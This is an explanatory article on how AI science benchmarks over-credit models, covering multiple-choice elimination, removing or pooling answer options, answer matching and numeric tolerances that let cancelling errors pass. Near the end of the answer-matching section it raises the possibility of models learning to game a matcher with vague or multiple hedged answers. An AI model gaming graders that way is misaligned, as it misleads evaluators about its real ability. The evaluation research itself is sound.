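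The third, two-step format gives better evidence because the model must answer before it sees the options. Models sometimes derived the right answer and then picked the wrong letter, so the researchers counted a question as solved if either the free answer or the later choice was right, which gave the model two chances. Even so, the three largest non-reasoning models scored higher when they could reason with the options in view. Reasoning models did better in the two-step format, but they could reason again after seeing the options. When the researchers switched off this second round of reasoning in the Qwen3 models, they too did better with the options in view from the start, by a wider margin than the non-reasoning models. Strict grading of free answers can't easily explain these results, since a model whose free answer was right but badly formatted could still choose the matching option.

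Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice remains a good proxy for free-text performance if the model finishes reasoning before it sees the options. They list GPQA Diamond among their benchmarks but give no separate result for it. They also found that harder option sets, such as MMLU-Pro's, did not reliably reduce exploitation of the options. That fits the arithmetic above and the earlier evidence that many of MMLU-Pro's added distractors are implausible.

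Options can make reasoning models less accurate. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), researchers removed the options from HiToM, a test of reasoning about what people believe about one another's beliefs. Reasoning models improved substantially, while the accuracy of Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. When the options were shown, the reasoning models had often abandoned step-by-step deduction and looked for superficial reasons to support an option. One possible reason these results differ from those in physics is that a physics problem gives the solver units and limits to check the options against, while a story about beliefs does not.

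### Pooled options on newer models

The 2026 study closest to a replication, *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues), keeps the options but makes them harder to eliminate. It pools the options from several questions on the same topic into one list, and the model must match each question to its answer. For GPQA, each list has 20 options from five questions. A model that knows the answer should still recognise it, but a model that was choosing the least implausible of four options must now also rule out plausible answers to four other questions. The table gives the drop in accuracy, which Eltahir and colleagues call the *elimination credit*, in percentage points.

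| Model | GPQA, separate / pooled | Credit | MMLU-Pro, separate / pooled | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% / 81.2% | 7.5 | 89.8% / 88.6% | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.5% / 50.8% | 14.7 | 76.5% / 68.7% | 7.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.1% / 37.6% | 13.5 | 72.5% / 51.8% | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.4% / 35.4% | 7.0 | 56.1% / 44.2% | 11.9 |

The models answered with thinking switched off or at its lowest setting, so these results don't show what reasoning adds. Regrouping the questions moved accuracy by up to 3 points, so the 1.2-point drop for Gemini 3.8 Flash on MMLU-Pro may be noise, but its 7.5-point drop on GPQA is too large to be.

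The elimination credit includes ordinary guessing, because pooling cuts the chance that a blind guess is right from 25% to 5%. If Gemini 3.8 Flash guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer, pooling would lower its GPQA score by about 3 points, so more than half of its measured drop needs another explanation. Under the same assumption, Gemma 4 26B would lose 13 points, nearly all of its measured drop.

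A model can also often tell which options belong to which question. On a reading test called QuALITY, 82 to 97% of the models' picks came from the question's own four options. In a pool of physics answers, the units would often show which options belong to the question, and the model could then eliminate much as before. The credit may therefore miss part of the gain from elimination. It could also overstate the gain if other questions' answers mislead a model that would have been right in free text. The longer prompt doesn't seem to cause the drop, since every model did at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice when the QuALITY pools were filled with unrelated answers instead.

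### Taking the right answer away

Another way to detect elimination is to replace the right answer with an option such as "none of the above". A model that has derived the answer should choose the new option, whereas one that looks for the least bad option will probably choose a distractor.

Models appeared to do poorly in early tests that replaced the right answer with "none of the above". In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose that option more than 48.5% of the time. *None of the Others* (2025) made the same kind of replacement in MMLU and other question sets, and accuracy fell by 10% to 92.5%, depending on the model. The paper attributes the largest drops to models relying almost exclusively on approximate matching.

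That conclusion is too strong, because a model can derive the right answer and still not choose "none of the above". In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had people check models' working on 300 grade-school arithmetic problems. In one version, "Something else" was always the right option. GPT-3.5's working was correct on 80% of these problems, but it chose "Something else" on only 17%. Some models recalculated repeatedly to reach one of the listed numbers. GPT-4o chose "Something else" on 98% of the problems, although its working was correct on only 93%, so at least 5% of its answers earned credit with faulty working. This can happen because a wrong calculation that matches none of the listed numbers also leads to "Something else".

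Raman and colleagues used a more balanced design. For questions with k options, they replaced the right answer with "No other option is correct" in one question out of k and replaced a distractor with it in the rest, so always choosing it scored no better than guessing. The reasoning models first answered without options, then saw this list and could reason again. Most scored 10 to 20 points lower than when they saw the ordinary options from the start. When the right answer was missing, the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 chose the new option 58% of the time. It rarely did so when the right answer was listed, so the 58% doesn't just reflect a general preference for that option.

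The other 42% may include many questions that the model couldn't solve in the first place. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, exclude such questions. They gave newer models 1,118 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro three times each and kept, for each model, the ones it got right every time. They then deleted the right option, told the model to abstain if no option was valid, and announced a penalty for wrong choices. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 10% of the questions it had reliably solved. The figure was 9% for Gemini 3.0 Flash, 19% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 46% for the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano.

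When Kim and Jung stated only the penalties and did not mention that every option might be wrong, the figure for Gemini 3.0 Flash rose from 9% to 31%. An ordinary benchmark prompt gives a model even less reason to reject the list. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. In a smaller test on 340 MMLU questions from several fields, GPT-5 Mini chose a wrong option on 42% of the questions it had reliably solved, compared with 13% in mathematics. This may be because verbal options, unlike mathematical ones, can be partly right.

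These percentages do not measure the share of credited answers that lack a valid derivation, because a model may derive the right answer, fail to find it on the list, and decide that its own calculation is more likely to be wrong than the question. The announced scoring encouraged choosing an option anyway. A right answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining scored 0, so choosing an option had a positive expected score if its chance of being right was above 20%. Kim and Jung removed questions where one of the remaining options might be valid, but they acknowledge that some ambiguity may remain. Their result does show that models sometimes choose an option that their own correct derivation would rule out.

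Eltahir and colleagues deleted correct answers from their pools too. Gemini 3.8 Flash, again without extended thinking, still gave an answer to 38% of the GPQA questions whose correct option was missing, including questions it would have got wrong anyway. Wording changed the result here as well. On QuALITY, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the unanswerable questions when only the instructions allowed "none", and 24% when each question had its own list with "none of these" as an option.

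### Is elimination invalid reasoning?

Elimination can be a logically valid argument. If the answer is A, B, C or D, and B, C and D are all false, then it is A. The argument needs the premise that the list contains the answer, which the test format supplies. Under the definition used here, elimination is still not a valid derivation, because it can't establish the answer without the list. In the pulley question, the checks on units and equal masses prove that three formulas are wrong. On their own, they don't prove that the first is right, since g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + 2m₂) passes both checks and is wrong.

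Back-substitution can prove an answer correct without assuming that the list of options is complete. If a solver finds that 4.97 satisfies the black-body equation and shows that the equation has only one positive solution, it has established the answer to within rounding. But the list supplied the candidate, so the solver has not shown that it could have found the number itself.

Elimination often doesn't even prove the answer, because a solver may rule out two options and guess between the others, or may rule out an option by mistake. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) uses a grading rubric for GPQA Diamond that scores the final option and the reasoning separately. The rubric treats elimination as a reasoning failure when it is unsupported or rests on invented claims, but doesn't penalise it when the solver gives sound reasons for rejecting each option.

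Elimination arguably deserves some credit, because scientists use units, limits and orders of magnitude to catch mistakes, and a model that can do this knows some physics. But a researcher working on a new problem rarely has a short list that is guaranteed to contain the answer. The options on a test may not contain it either. In the electron question, a solver could correctly rule out 0.93, 2.05 and 3.21 × 10⁻¹⁴ J as too far from the true energy, conclude that the answer must be 1.37 × 10⁻¹⁴ J, and get the mark even though that value is 8% too high.

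## How far do scores fall when the options are removed?

Comparing scores with and without options, as Raman and colleagues do, is fair only if the questions make sense without their options and the grader marks correct free-form answers as correct. Calculation problems come closest to meeting both conditions because their answers are numbers.

### The same problems by letter and by calculation

Ran and colleagues compared scores with and without answer options in August 2026 while building AtmosCoder-Bench, a benchmark in which models answer atmospheric science problems by writing programs. They used an older benchmark, AtmosSci-Bench, which has 670 items made by filling 67 problem templates with ten sets of numbers each. In option mode, the model saw four options and returned a letter. In code mode, it saw only the stem and wrote a Python function. The researchers ran the function and compared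 its output with the reference answer.

The last column is the chance-corrected letter score minus the computed score at 20% tolerance.

| Model | Letter | Computed, 5% | Computed, 10% | Computed, 20% | Letter, chance-corrected | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 60.0% | 61.0% | 61.9% | 92.7% | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5% | 53.0% | 54.6% | 55.7% | 84.7% | 29.0 |
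| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 43.3% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 84.1% | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 49.6% | 50.6% | 53.0% | 73.5% | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3% | 27.2% | 28.1% | 29.6% | 51.1% | 21.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.0% | 19.3% | 20.0% | 21.9% | 42.7% | 20.8 |

The letter scores for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen come from the AtmosSci-Bench paper. Ran and colleagues tested the other three models in both modes themselves.

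At the usual 5% tolerance, raw scores fall by 30 to 45 points when the options are removed. Strict grading of nearly right answers, such as those computed with a slightly different constant, explains little of this gap. The researchers regraded the same outputs at 10% and 20%, and going from 5% to 20% raised scores by only 1.9 to 3.4 points, so most of the wrong numbers were off by more than a fifth. Blind guessing explains some of the rest. With the 20% tolerance and the correction for chance, the gap is still 20 to 39 points.

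### Defective reference answers

A wrong reference answer can also create a gap. A model that computes the true value is marked wrong in code mode, but in option mode it may still pick the option the benchmark treats as correct. Ran and colleagues audited the templates with language models. They counted a template as defective only if two models judged it faulty and two others, solving it without seeing the key, either agreed on an answer that differed from the key or disagreed with each other. After they cleared two templates whose keys only used a different unit, 19 of the 67 templates still counted as defective, covering 190 items.

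Removing those items raised computed scores by 6 to 18 points and letter scores by 2 to 6. On the remaining 480 items, the chance-corrected gap at 20% tolerance was 12.1 points for GPT-5.5, 15.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 26.7 for DeepSeek-V4-flash. Defective keys therefore account for a large part of the original gap, 8 to 15 points for these three models. The other three models have no figure for the reduced set because their published letter scores cover only the full set.

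Results on the 190 discarded items can also be calculated from the scores on the full and reduced sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the keyed option on about 89% of them, although its computed answer matched the key on only about 14%. For GPT-5.5, the figures are about 66% and 8%. Both solvers contradicted the key in nine of the 19 templates, and a sound derivation is unlikely to lead to those keys. Some of the discarded stems may simply be ambiguous, with the options showing which reading the writer intended.

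The 12-to-27-point gap is less precise than one would expect from 480 items, because models tend to get all ten versions of a template right or all ten wrong. A gap of 12 points amounts to about six of the 48 remaining templates. The audit could also have biased the gap in either direction. It may have discarded some problems that were merely hard, since solvers disagree on those too, and it may have missed some wrong answer keys because it flagged a key only when several models disagreed with it.

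### What else differs between the two modes

Models earned some of their marks in option mode by choosing the option nearest to the value they had calculated. When a model's program gave a badly wrong value, its option-mode response often reached the same value and then picked the closest option. In the clearest cases, the response included a statement that the value was not on the list. Ran and colleagues do not give a count, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from this.

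Chandak and colleagues show that Gemma 3 27B got the nitrogen entropy item discussed earlier wrong in the same way. With or without the options, the model calculated only the entropy gained by the gas. When given the options, it chose 3.2 J/K as the closest value instead of the correct answer, zero.

Option mode also helps on problems that ask for several quantities, because a model may not need to calculate all of them. If each option lists a temperature, a pressure and a density, a model that can calculate only the temperature may still be able to identify the right option, whereas in code mode it needs all three values. Ran and colleagues found problems where the model received credit for its chosen letter even though its program got at least one quantity wrong.

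Code mode also requires a working program, which could lower the score of a model that knows the physics but codes badly. To check this, the researchers had some models also answer the 436 AtmosCoder-Bench problems in prose. For the six general-purpose configurations tested, the code and prose scores were within about three points of each other. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 90.8% with code and 88.1% in prose. DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 81.7% with code and 83.1% in prose. Coding is therefore unlikely to explain the gaps for those two models. Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 did not take the prose test, so their gaps are better read as upper bounds on the effect of removing the options.

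It is harder to rule out a problem with the stems, which were written to go with options. Gemini 3.1 Pro computed the right answer to 96.0% of the AtmosCoder-Bench problems, but to only 78.3% of the 480 AtmosSci-Bench items left after the audit. The first figure is biased upward, because Ran and colleagues used Gemini as one of the models to confirm their reference answers. But they also had an expert read every AtmosCoder-Bench problem and removed the ambiguous ones. Some of the remaining AtmosSci-Bench stems may omit a constant or convention that can be inferred from the options. In that case, part of the 12 to 27 points reflects missing information in the stem, not a shortcut.

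### Grading free answers in words

Answer matching can grade answers that a numeric check can't, such as a mechanism, a compound or a phrase. Humanity's Last Exam uses it for short answers. In the version used by Chandak and colleagues, a model is given the question, the reference answer and the free response. The response may say more than the reference but must cover everything in it, and a number must be within 1% of the reference value.

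Because the matcher has a reference answer, it does not need to be able to solve the problem. The more common practice is to ask a model to judge a response without a reference, which requires the model to work out whether the answer is right.

To compare grading methods, Chandak and colleagues used *Scott's π*, which measures how often two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. Let P_o be the share of responses on which they agree, and let p and q be the shares that each marks correct. With m = (p + q)/2, the agreement expected by chance is P_e = m² + (1 − m)², and

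π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose that 70% of a model's answers are right. A useless grader that passes every answer agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but its π is about −0.18. A grader that passes 70% of the answers and agrees with the truth on 90% of all answers has a π of 0.76.

The researchers first tested the methods on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems for which a rule-based program can reliably check free-form answers. The model taking the test was Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows each method's agreement with the program.

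| Method | Scott's π |
| --- | --- |
| Multiple choice, scored by which option the model finds most likely as a continuation | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Each option shown separately, to accept or reject | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B matching against the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matching against the reference answer | 0.98 |

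A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters did far better than a judge with 671 billion that lacked the reference answer. In 85% of the cases where ordinary multiple choice disagreed with the program, it had credited the model for a problem the model got wrong in free text. Showing the options separately gave about the right overall accuracy, roughly 50% against 52%, but its π was only 0.43 because it credited different questions.

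The contrast between 0.26 and 0.97 is somewhat unfair to multiple choice, because the matcher and the program grade the same response, while multiple choice requires a new attempt at the problem. A model that answers the same free-response question twice may be right only once, so even two free-response attempts would not agree perfectly. But this variation should produce errors in both directions, and the errors here mostly favoured the model.

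No program can check the answers for GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so two of the researchers graded nearly 800 responses from each benchmark by hand. The best matchers agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without the reference answer did worse. For the strongest of these judges, more than 80% of the errors were wrong answers marked as correct. The humans also graded by comparing responses with the reference, so these results show that a matcher can make that comparison as a person would, but they don't test whether the reference is right.

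### GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro without their options

Chandak and colleagues had to filter both benchmarks, because some stems make no sense without the options and others rely on them to show how specific the answer should be.

For MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V3 rated how well each of about 12,000 questions could stand alone, and the researchers kept the roughly 5,500 with high ratings. They drew 800 from these, balanced across subjects. Two annotators then kept only the questions that both considered specific enough and that had a single right answer, which left 493. GPQA Diamond was small enough for the annotators to read all 198 questions, and 126 passed.

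On those 126 questions, accuracy fell by more than 20 points across the 17 models when the options were removed, and the best models scored about 60%. For a model that scores 60% without options, blind guessing accounts for about 10 points of the fall. That leaves at least 10 points for elimination, wording cues and other advantages of seeing the options.

These scores are out of date because the models, which include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are from 2025 or earlier. The filtered question sets have remained in use. *In-Place Feedback* (2025), for example, used both sets to test how models respond to corrections.

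Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, removed the options from GPQA Diamond questions. For the 11 models that answered in both formats, mean accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best score fell from 91% to 77%. Five models graded the free answers against the reference by majority vote, and none graded its own answers. Pairs of graders agreed well, with Cohen's κ (a measure similar to Scott's π) between 0.73 and 0.92.

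Guessing explains most of the fall in the mean score. A model that scores 51% without options would score about 63% with them if it guessed blindly on the questions it had missed, which leaves 3 of the 15 points unexplained. The top score would rise from 77% to about 83%, leaving 8 of the 14 points unexplained. For the audited atmospheric science items, at 20% tolerance, the same calculation leaves 9 points unexplained for GPT-5.5, 12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20 for DeepSeek-V4-flash.

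Even the 8 points may overstate the effect of shortcuts. Chen describes no filter for questions that need their options, whereas the annotators in the 2025 study rejected 72 of the 198 questions. Including such questions would lower free-answer scores even if no model had used a shortcut. In Chen's experiment, all 18 models that gave free answers failed the same 10 of the 79 questions with complete results. With options, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Those 10 questions may be very hard, or their stems may allow several defensible answers. The count of 10 drops to 3 if an answer needs only one grader's approval and rises to 19 if it needs every grader's.

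The 79 questions are also easier, on average, than the 130 Chen started with. Chen dropped the other 51 because at least one model refused to answer or ran out of space, which happened mostly on the hardest questions.

Chen's best score with options was 91%, while the leading models now reach 95% or more. Testing those models on the 126 filtered questions without the options would be cheap and would show how much of their score still depends on seeing them.

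### Larger falls in medicine and news

Scores in other fields mostly fall a lot too. *From Small to Large* (2026) removed the options from 2,576 medical exam questions, and mean accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 50.9%. Individual models lost roughly 24 to 40 points. If every question had four options, guessing would account for about 12 of the 31 points lost on average. Some of the rest probably comes from how the questions are worded, since medical exams often ask for the best next step among those offered, and a sensible answer given without seeing the options may not match the key.

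This is less likely with news questions, because they ask about specific events. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared 850 pairs of answers to questions about one day's news. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without, depending on which of three models graded the answers. It fell 22 points for the weakest chatbot, GPT-4o mini, and 11 to 13 points for the strongest. Guessing alone would produce some of that difference, since a weaker model guesses on more questions.

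A small clinical test found no consistent advantage for either format. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six patient cases, each with and without answer options, and 16 of the 42 verdicts changed with the format. In 10 of those, the model failed with options and passed without them, and in the other 6 the reverse happened. Six of the 10 came from a single case about a patient's neck, so the result is weak evidence about clinical questions in general. That case does show that a misleading option can draw nearly every model away from an answer it would otherwise have given.

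### Do the rankings change?

In the atmospheric science results, answer options raise some models' scores more than others', which distorts comparisons between models. DeepSeek-V4-flash beats GPT-5.5 by 8 points when both choose from lettered options but loses by 6 when both compute the answer. On the audited items, it leads by 4 points with options and trails by 8 without them.

Chandak and colleagues found larger changes among their 17 models, some of them statistically significant. On the filtered GPQA Diamond questions, WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell well down the ranking without options. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did the same. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. The researchers suggest that developers had tuned these three models for chat, where users ask open questions.

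The pooled-options test described earlier changed rankings much less. Eltahir and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between separate and pooled options on GPQA and 0.96 on MMLU-Pro. This may be partly because their eleven models differ widely in ability, with GPQA scores from 31% to 89%, so a few points rarely change the order. Models with similar scores did change places. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 26B leads gpt-oss-20b by 72.5% to 68.1% with separate options but trails it by 51.8% to 55.2% with pooled ones. A multiple-choice score could therefore mislead a buyer choosing between two similar models, even though it reliably separates strong models from weak ones.

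### What answer matching cannot do

Filtering changes what a benchmark covers. Together, the steps removed more than half of the questions, and the remaining MMLU-Pro set has far fewer from law, psychology and history. Questions with numeric answers remain more often because they tend to have one answer and make clear what kind of answer is needed without a list of options. The loss is modest for physics and engineering. But a model's free-answer score on the filtered set can be fairly compared only with its multiple-choice score on the same questions, not with a published score on the full benchmark.

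Matching also requires a question with one right answer or a complete list of right answers. Otherwise, the matcher will reject a correct response that differs from the reference. Matching suits proofs poorly because two sound proofs of the same theorem may have little in common.

The most serious gap in the evidence is the lack of tests on models that have learned to exploit the matcher. Chandak and colleagues tested matchers on ordinary responses, where the choice of matcher made little difference to the rankings and no matcher clearly favoured its own answers. They did not test models that give vague answers or several answers at once in the hope that one will pass. Their instructions to the matcher may let such responses pass, because they allow a response to contain additional possible answers as long as it covers the reference. A model that wrote "2.01 s, or 2.07 s if the amplitude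 matters" might be marked correct whichever of the two values was the reference. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside matched ones, so that a model that does well only under the matcher would raise suspicion.

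## Which mistakes pass inside a numeric tolerance?

A numeric question has no options to eliminate, but a model can still get the mark with faulty working if the fault barely changes the number. For a reference answer g and a relative tolerance τ, the rule given earlier for SciBench becomes

|x − g| ≤ τ|g|

Benchmarks differ widely in their choice of τ:

- Wang and colleagues allow 5% on every textbook problem in SciBench.
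- Nusrat (2026), in *MedPhysBench*, allows 0.5%, 1% or 2% on calculations in medical physics, depending on the type.
- Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, allow 1% on standard mechanics problems. On harder ones they start from 1% and take account of how sensitive the answer is to small numerical changes.
- Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *QCBench*, have two rules for chemistry calculations. One allows an error of one part in a million. The other, which they use for their main results, also compares the number of decimal places with the reference.
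- Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SCICODE-VERIFIED*, found tests in SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, that allowed only one part in 10¹⁵.

### Why graders need a tolerance

A model that makes no mistakes will often get an answer slightly different from the reference, because the reference contains rounding error. The SciBench black-body problem mentioned earlier has a reference answer of 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶, but calculating at full precision gives 2.08 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is 1% lower. The textbook's solution probably uses a rounded intermediate value, since the result depends on e raised to the power −38.32, and changing that exponent to −38.31 raises the answer by 1%. A grader with a tolerance of 0.5% would reject the more accurate answer.

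Physical constants and table values cause similar differences. Taking the acceleration of gravity as 10 m/s² instead of 9.81 changes a weight by 2%. Two solvers who read the same property from a table may interpolate differently, or use editions that disagree in the third digit.

The tolerance has to scale with the reference answer. One QCBench problem has the reference answer 3.548 × 10⁻²⁷, and Gemma 3 27B answered 3.54 × 10⁻²⁴, about a thousand times too large. Xie and colleagues point out that the difference still looks tiny if a grader subtracts one number from the other. NumPy's `allclose`, the kind of comparison SciCode uses, has the same problem. By default it adds an absolute allowance of 10⁻⁸, so it treats any two numbers this small as equal unless the programmer changes the setting.

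### What a fixed percentage lets through

An approximation can pass well outside the range where a physicist would use it, as the small-angle pendulum formula did earlier. The Newtonian formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², underestimates the energy by less than 5% at speeds up to about a quarter of the speed of light, so on SciBench a model could ignore relativity for an electron at 70,000 km/s and still be marked correct. With a 1% tolerance, the formula would fail above about 11% of the speed of light.

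A large mistake can pass a 5% tolerance because of the scale on which chemists and physicists report some quantities. Barium hydroxide releases two hydroxide ions per formula unit, so a 0.005 mol/L solution has a pH of 12.00. A model that counts only one ion gets the concentration wrong by a factor of two, but its pH of 11.70 is only 2.5% off. The same can happen with temperatures in kelvin. If dissolving a salt cools water from 298 K to 293 K, a model that gets the sign of the heat wrong answers 303 K, which is only 3.4% too high.

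When answers are in kelvin, a model can also pass by guessing a typical value. If it always answers 298 K (room temperature), it is within 5% of every reference answer between about 284 K and 314 K.

A lucky guess is easier to quantify. Suppose a model knows only that the answer lies within a certain factor of ten, and its guess is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale. The accepted answers run from g(1 − τ) to g(1 + τ), so if they all lie inside the range, the chance of a pass is

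ln((1 + τ)/(1 − τ)) / ln 10

| Tolerance | Range of one factor of ten | Range of two factors of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 17.6% | 8.8% |

With a 5% tolerance, a blind guess within the right factor of ten is correct less than half as often as a blind guess among ten options. The two are equally likely to be correct at a tolerance of about 11.5%, and at 20% the numeric guess is more likely to be correct.

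A model may get the power of ten right because the question states it. SciBench stores an answer of 2.2 × 10⁻³¹ m as the number 2.2 with the unit "10⁻³¹ m". QCBench, which includes problems from SciBench, adds the answer's unit to the question. If that unit contains the power of ten, the model only has to find a number between 1 and 10.

### A benchmark that measured its own blind spots

MedPhysBench covers calculations that hospital physicists do by hand, such as calibrating a radiotherapy beam or working out how thick a shielding wall must be. Ten programs generate the problems at three levels of difficulty, with new numbers each time, and other code computes the reference answers. Nusrat could therefore vary the inputs to test how much tolerance each type of problem needs and which mistakes fall within it.

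To set the tolerance, Nusrat took 300 problems of each type and level and randomly changed every decimal input by up to 0.05% in either direction, about the most that rounding to four figures can change a number. Nusrat did this 20 times per problem and recorded the largest shift in the answer, then took the 99th percentile of these shifts across the problems and added the error from rounding the final answer. The tolerance is the smallest of 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% that covers the total.

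| Calculation | Effect of input rounding | Rounding of the final answer | Tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam calibration | 0.25% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Machine setting for a treatment | 0.31% | 0.50% | 1% |
| Dose from a radioactive source in the body | 0.17% | 0.50% | 2% |
| Radioactive decay | 0.82% | 0.50% | 2% |

Decay problems need a wider tolerance because some ask for an elapsed time, t = ln(A₀/A)/λ, where A₀ and A are the starting and ending activities and λ is the decay constant. When the activity has fallen by only about a tenth, the logarithm is close to zero, so a small error in either activity causes a much larger percentage error in t. The procedure gave a 1% tolerance for the dose from an implanted source, but Nusrat doubled it because solvers have to calculate and round several distances first. Rounding those distances changed the dose by up to 1.0% in 10,000 test problems.

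The procedure assumes that a solver keeps enough digits in its intermediate results, and Nusrat checked this only for those distances. But the procedure ties each tolerance to the arithmetic of the problem, whereas SciBench applies the same 5% to every textbook problem.

Before running any model, Nusrat had also listed 97 mistakes that a physicist might make. They range from leaving out a correction factor to using the wrong logarithm. Some apply at more than one level, which makes 180 combinations of mistake and level. For each combination, Nusrat computed the resulting wrong answer on 500 problems and counted how often the grader rejected it.

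The grader rejected most wrong answers when the mistake was large. In the 146 combinations where the mistake's typical effect was at least twice the tolerance, it rejected between 71% and 100% of the wrong answers, and in 134 of these combinations it rejected at least 95%. In the 26 combinations where the typical effect was smaller than the tolerance, it rejected at most 48%. The table lists some of the mistakes that mostly passed, with the isocentric correction for comparison.

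| Mistake | Rejected |
| --- | --- |
| Leaving out the polarity correction in a beam calibration | 0% |
| Leaving out the electrometer correction in a beam calibration | 0% |
| Using the equation for the wrong position of the lead foil | 0% |
| Skipping the lead-foil conversion altogether | 1% |
| Looking up two scatter factors at each other's field sizes | 1% |
| Ignoring how tissue absorbs and scatters radiation from an implanted source | 2–11% |
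| Using the recombination formula for the wrong type of beam | 44–45% |
| Leaving out the inverse-square correction for an isocentric treatment | 100% |

These percentages don't show how often models make the mistakes. They show how often a mistake would go unnoticed if a model made it.

The result in the last row depends heavily on the tolerance. In an isocentric treatment, the centre of the tumour is closer to the radiation source than the point at which the machine was calibrated, so the dose per unit of machine output is higher. Ignoring this raises the machine setting by 3.0% to 6.5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ignored it in 19 of 20 problems, and all 19 answers failed at the 1% tolerance. The smaller errors would have passed at SciBench's 5% tolerance. Of the model's 38 failures on the whole test, 21 were within 5% of the reference, so the wider tolerance would have raised its score from 93.7%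 to 97.2%.

A wider tolerance helps a model with a systematic flaw like this one more than a model with erratic errors. Of gpt-oss-20b's 141 failures, 102 were off by more than 5%.

### Two errors that cancel

Calibrating a beam means measuring it with a small gas-filled chamber and multiplying the reading by several corrections, most of them close to 1. Nusrat prints one of these problems in full, with a reference answer of 1.018 centigray (a unit of dose) per monitor unit (the machine's own unit of output). Different mistakes in the calculation give the following results.

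| Mistake | Answer | Error | Within 0.5%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polarity correction left out | 1.0156 | −0.22% | Yes |
| Electrometer correction left out | 1.0195 | +0.16% | Yes |
| Recombination formula for a continuous beam, although the beam is pulsed | 1.0105 | −0.73% | No |
| Beam-quality figure 4.9 points too low | 1.0278 | +0.97% | No |
| Both the wrong recombination formula and the low beam-quality figure | 1.0203 | +0.24% | Yes |

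The recombination formula corrects for ions that recombine before the chamber can collect them. The beam-quality figure describes how deeply the beam penetrates and determines another correction. An error in either one alone puts the answer outside the tolerance, but one error lowers the answer and the other raises it, so a model that makes both is marked correct.

GPT-6 Luna used the wrong recombination formula, the one for continuous beams, in all 20 of its answers at the hardest calibration level. In 14 of them, its beam-quality figure was also 4.9 to 7.2 points too low. Seven of the 20 answers passed, including four with both errors. None of the 20 had a valid derivation, so P(correct | invalid), the share of invalid derivations whose final answers were marked correct, was 7 out of 20, or 35%, on these problems.

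To see how easily the errors cancel, Nusrat put both into the solution code for ten public problems of this type. Seven of the ten answers passed when the beam-quality figure was 4.9 points too low, and two passed when it was 7.2 points too low. Whether the errors cancel therefore depends on the numbers in each problem.

An error's cause can't be identified from its size either. Ten of GPT-6 Luna's wrong calibration answers were close to what a reference temperature of 20 °C instead of 22 °C would have given, but the model had used 20 °C in only three of them. All ten contained the recombination and beam-quality errors, which partly cancelled.

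The same calibration problems are unusually easy to pass by giving one fixed answer every time. Hospitals adjust their machines to give about the same output, so the reference answers lie close together. Nusrat chose the best single number for 500 problems and tested it on another 500, where it passed 29%. A random guess from a range spanning a factor of ten would pass only 0.4% at this tolerance. In every other type and level of problem, the best fixed answer passed at most 8%. On the 20 hardest calibration problems, a fixed answer would therefore get about six right. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large 3 got between 5 and 13, so a score near the bottom of that range is no evidence that a model can calibrate a beam.

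### Loosening the tolerance in chemistry

QCBench has 350 chemistry calculations from textbooks and existing benchmarks. Xie and colleagues tested 24 models on it, most of them from 2024 and 2025, and then regraded the raw numerical answers at several tolerances. Scores were much higher at the loosest tolerance than at the strictest.

| Model | Strictest | Loosest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | above 42% | above 80% |
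| Grok-3 | about 38% | about 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 33% | about 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 17% | about 43% |

The models' ranking changed little, but their scores roughly doubled. On the atmospheric science problems described earlier, Ran and colleagues found that widening the tolerance from 5% to 20% raised scores by only 1.9 to 3.4 points.

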